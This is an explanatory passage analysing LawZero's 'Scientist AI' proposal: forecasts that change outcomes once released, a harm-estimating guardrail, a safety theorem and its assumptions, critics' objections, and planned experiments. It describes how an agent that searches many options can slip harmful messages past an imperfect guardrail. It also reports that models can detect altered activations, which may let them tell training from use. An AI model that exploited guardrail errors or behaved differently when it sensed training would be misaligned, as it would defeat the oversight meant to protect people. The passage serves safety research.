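Sometimes no forecast can be correct once people act on it. Suppose the office publishes the gate's forecast of the probability that the logs will be lost. If the forecast is 0.2 or higher, staff make another copy, and the real probability falls to 0.05. If the forecast is lower, nobody acts and the real probability is 0.4. Any forecast of 0.2 or higher is therefore too high, and any lower forecast is too low.

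Scientist AI would treat the release of a forecast as an action with consequences of its own. For a question y in context x, it looks for a value q such that

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The "do" means the system sets the released value and predicts what follows, instead of treating the release as evidence about the past. In the election example, more than one q satisfies the equation. In the log example, no q satisfies it. The closest is 0.2, where the real probability would be 0.05.

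Separate code chooses which forecast to release, using rules that people have written and can audit. It might release the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, or release nothing. Somebody still has to decide what the rules should be. For an election, picking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm could amount to picking the winner, so releasing nothing seems better.

The office can avoid some of these problems by keeping the forecast private. But the gate's verdict still affects what happens, so the gate should estimate how likely harm would be *if the deletion ran*. An estimate that took the gate's own refusal into account could be close to zero, and it would be a serious mistake to approve the deletion on that basis.

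### The theorem and its assumptions

Honest training data and invariant training don't guarantee that an imperfect predictor is safe. The safety case therefore relies on the theorem described earlier, which shows that the probability that the predictor is dangerous is at most C × R. R is the share of dangerous predictors among comparable untrained ones, and C is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make that share. The theorem measures danger by how much the guarded predictor raises the log odds of a chosen harm, compared with releasing no predictions.

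The proof is short because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem requires C to be finite at every stage of training, but the result is reassuring only if C × R is small. Consequence invariance supports a low C but doesn't prove it, because danger could happen to correlate with something that training rewards.

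The argument that R is tiny treats a predictor's errors as a vector with one dimension for each question the predictor can answer. Suppose there are a million dimensions, and 100 of them matter for a particular harm. If the vector points in a random direction, about 0.01% of its squared length will lie in those 100 dimensions on average. If a predictor is dangerous only when at least 1% lies there, a standard bound puts the probability that it is dangerous below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

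Real networks make systematic errors. A network that has learned one false rule, such as "deleted folders can always be restored", will misjudge thousands of related questions in the same way. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recognise that their bound can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that training barely penalises. They expect such cases to be rare but haven't shown this for any specific harm.

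The argument is weakest when the guardrail checks an agent that can search through many options. In the earlier chatbot example, harm was almost impossible because the guardrail had to misjudge 10,000 messages, each with an independent 1% chance of error. Suppose the chatbot can instead try 1,500 different harmful messages on each of those 10,000 occasions. If the errors are still independent, the chance that at least one message gets through on every occasion is 99.7%. Harm no longer requires the guardrail's errors to form a pattern, because the chatbot can find an error each time by searching.

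Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave this case out of their argument. They exclude adversarial questions, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, harm from several predictors interacting, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and deliberate misuse of an honest predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) repeats the main exclusions and calls their paper a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Yet it describes Scientist AI as "the ideal solution" for monitoring other AI systems. The theorem doesn't support that description, since a monitor's main job is to check agents whose proposals may be adversarial.

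The paper includes a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the exact posterior. The guarded system therefore becomes safe if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over the whole deployment. That condition is also an assumption, and it can fail because many individually acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable risk.

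### Objections and replies

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that an honest predictor would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. In LawZero's design, the guardrail would estimate the harm from releasing this plan and could withhold it. But the guardrail would have to detect the danger in a long, unfamiliar plan, and simulation gates are least reliable when making predictions about such plans.

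A related criticism is that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to do this itself, giving the agent a safety goal alongside the user's goal. He expects similar mathematics to cover the resulting agent, but the published safety case does not cover it.

Other critics doubt that a system can learn enough about causes without acting, and *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* mentions a published critique along these lines. Bengio replies that the predictor can learn from records of what people and other agents did and what happened next. It could also estimate which new experiment would be most informative, and people or a guarded agent could carry it out. This answers the objection for actions that somebody has tried, but it helps less with dangerous deletions, which are rare in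 such records.

### Experiments so far

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose experiments but don't report any on a trained Scientist AI. In the April interview, Bengio described two planned comparisons. One would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model, which costs much less but loses the mathematical guarantee. LawZero had already found that most of the openly available models it tried lost performance on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new training method reduces a model's abilities.

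In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers altered the internal activity of language models while the models processed one sentence, by blanking out some values or adding random noise. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use similar alterations during training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. That matters for any method that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use, but the experiment doesn't test whether Scientist AI reports its predictions honestly.

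The safety case also suggests a way to test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by training score, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. Even if researchers randomly sampled 3,000 predictors and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 are dangerous.
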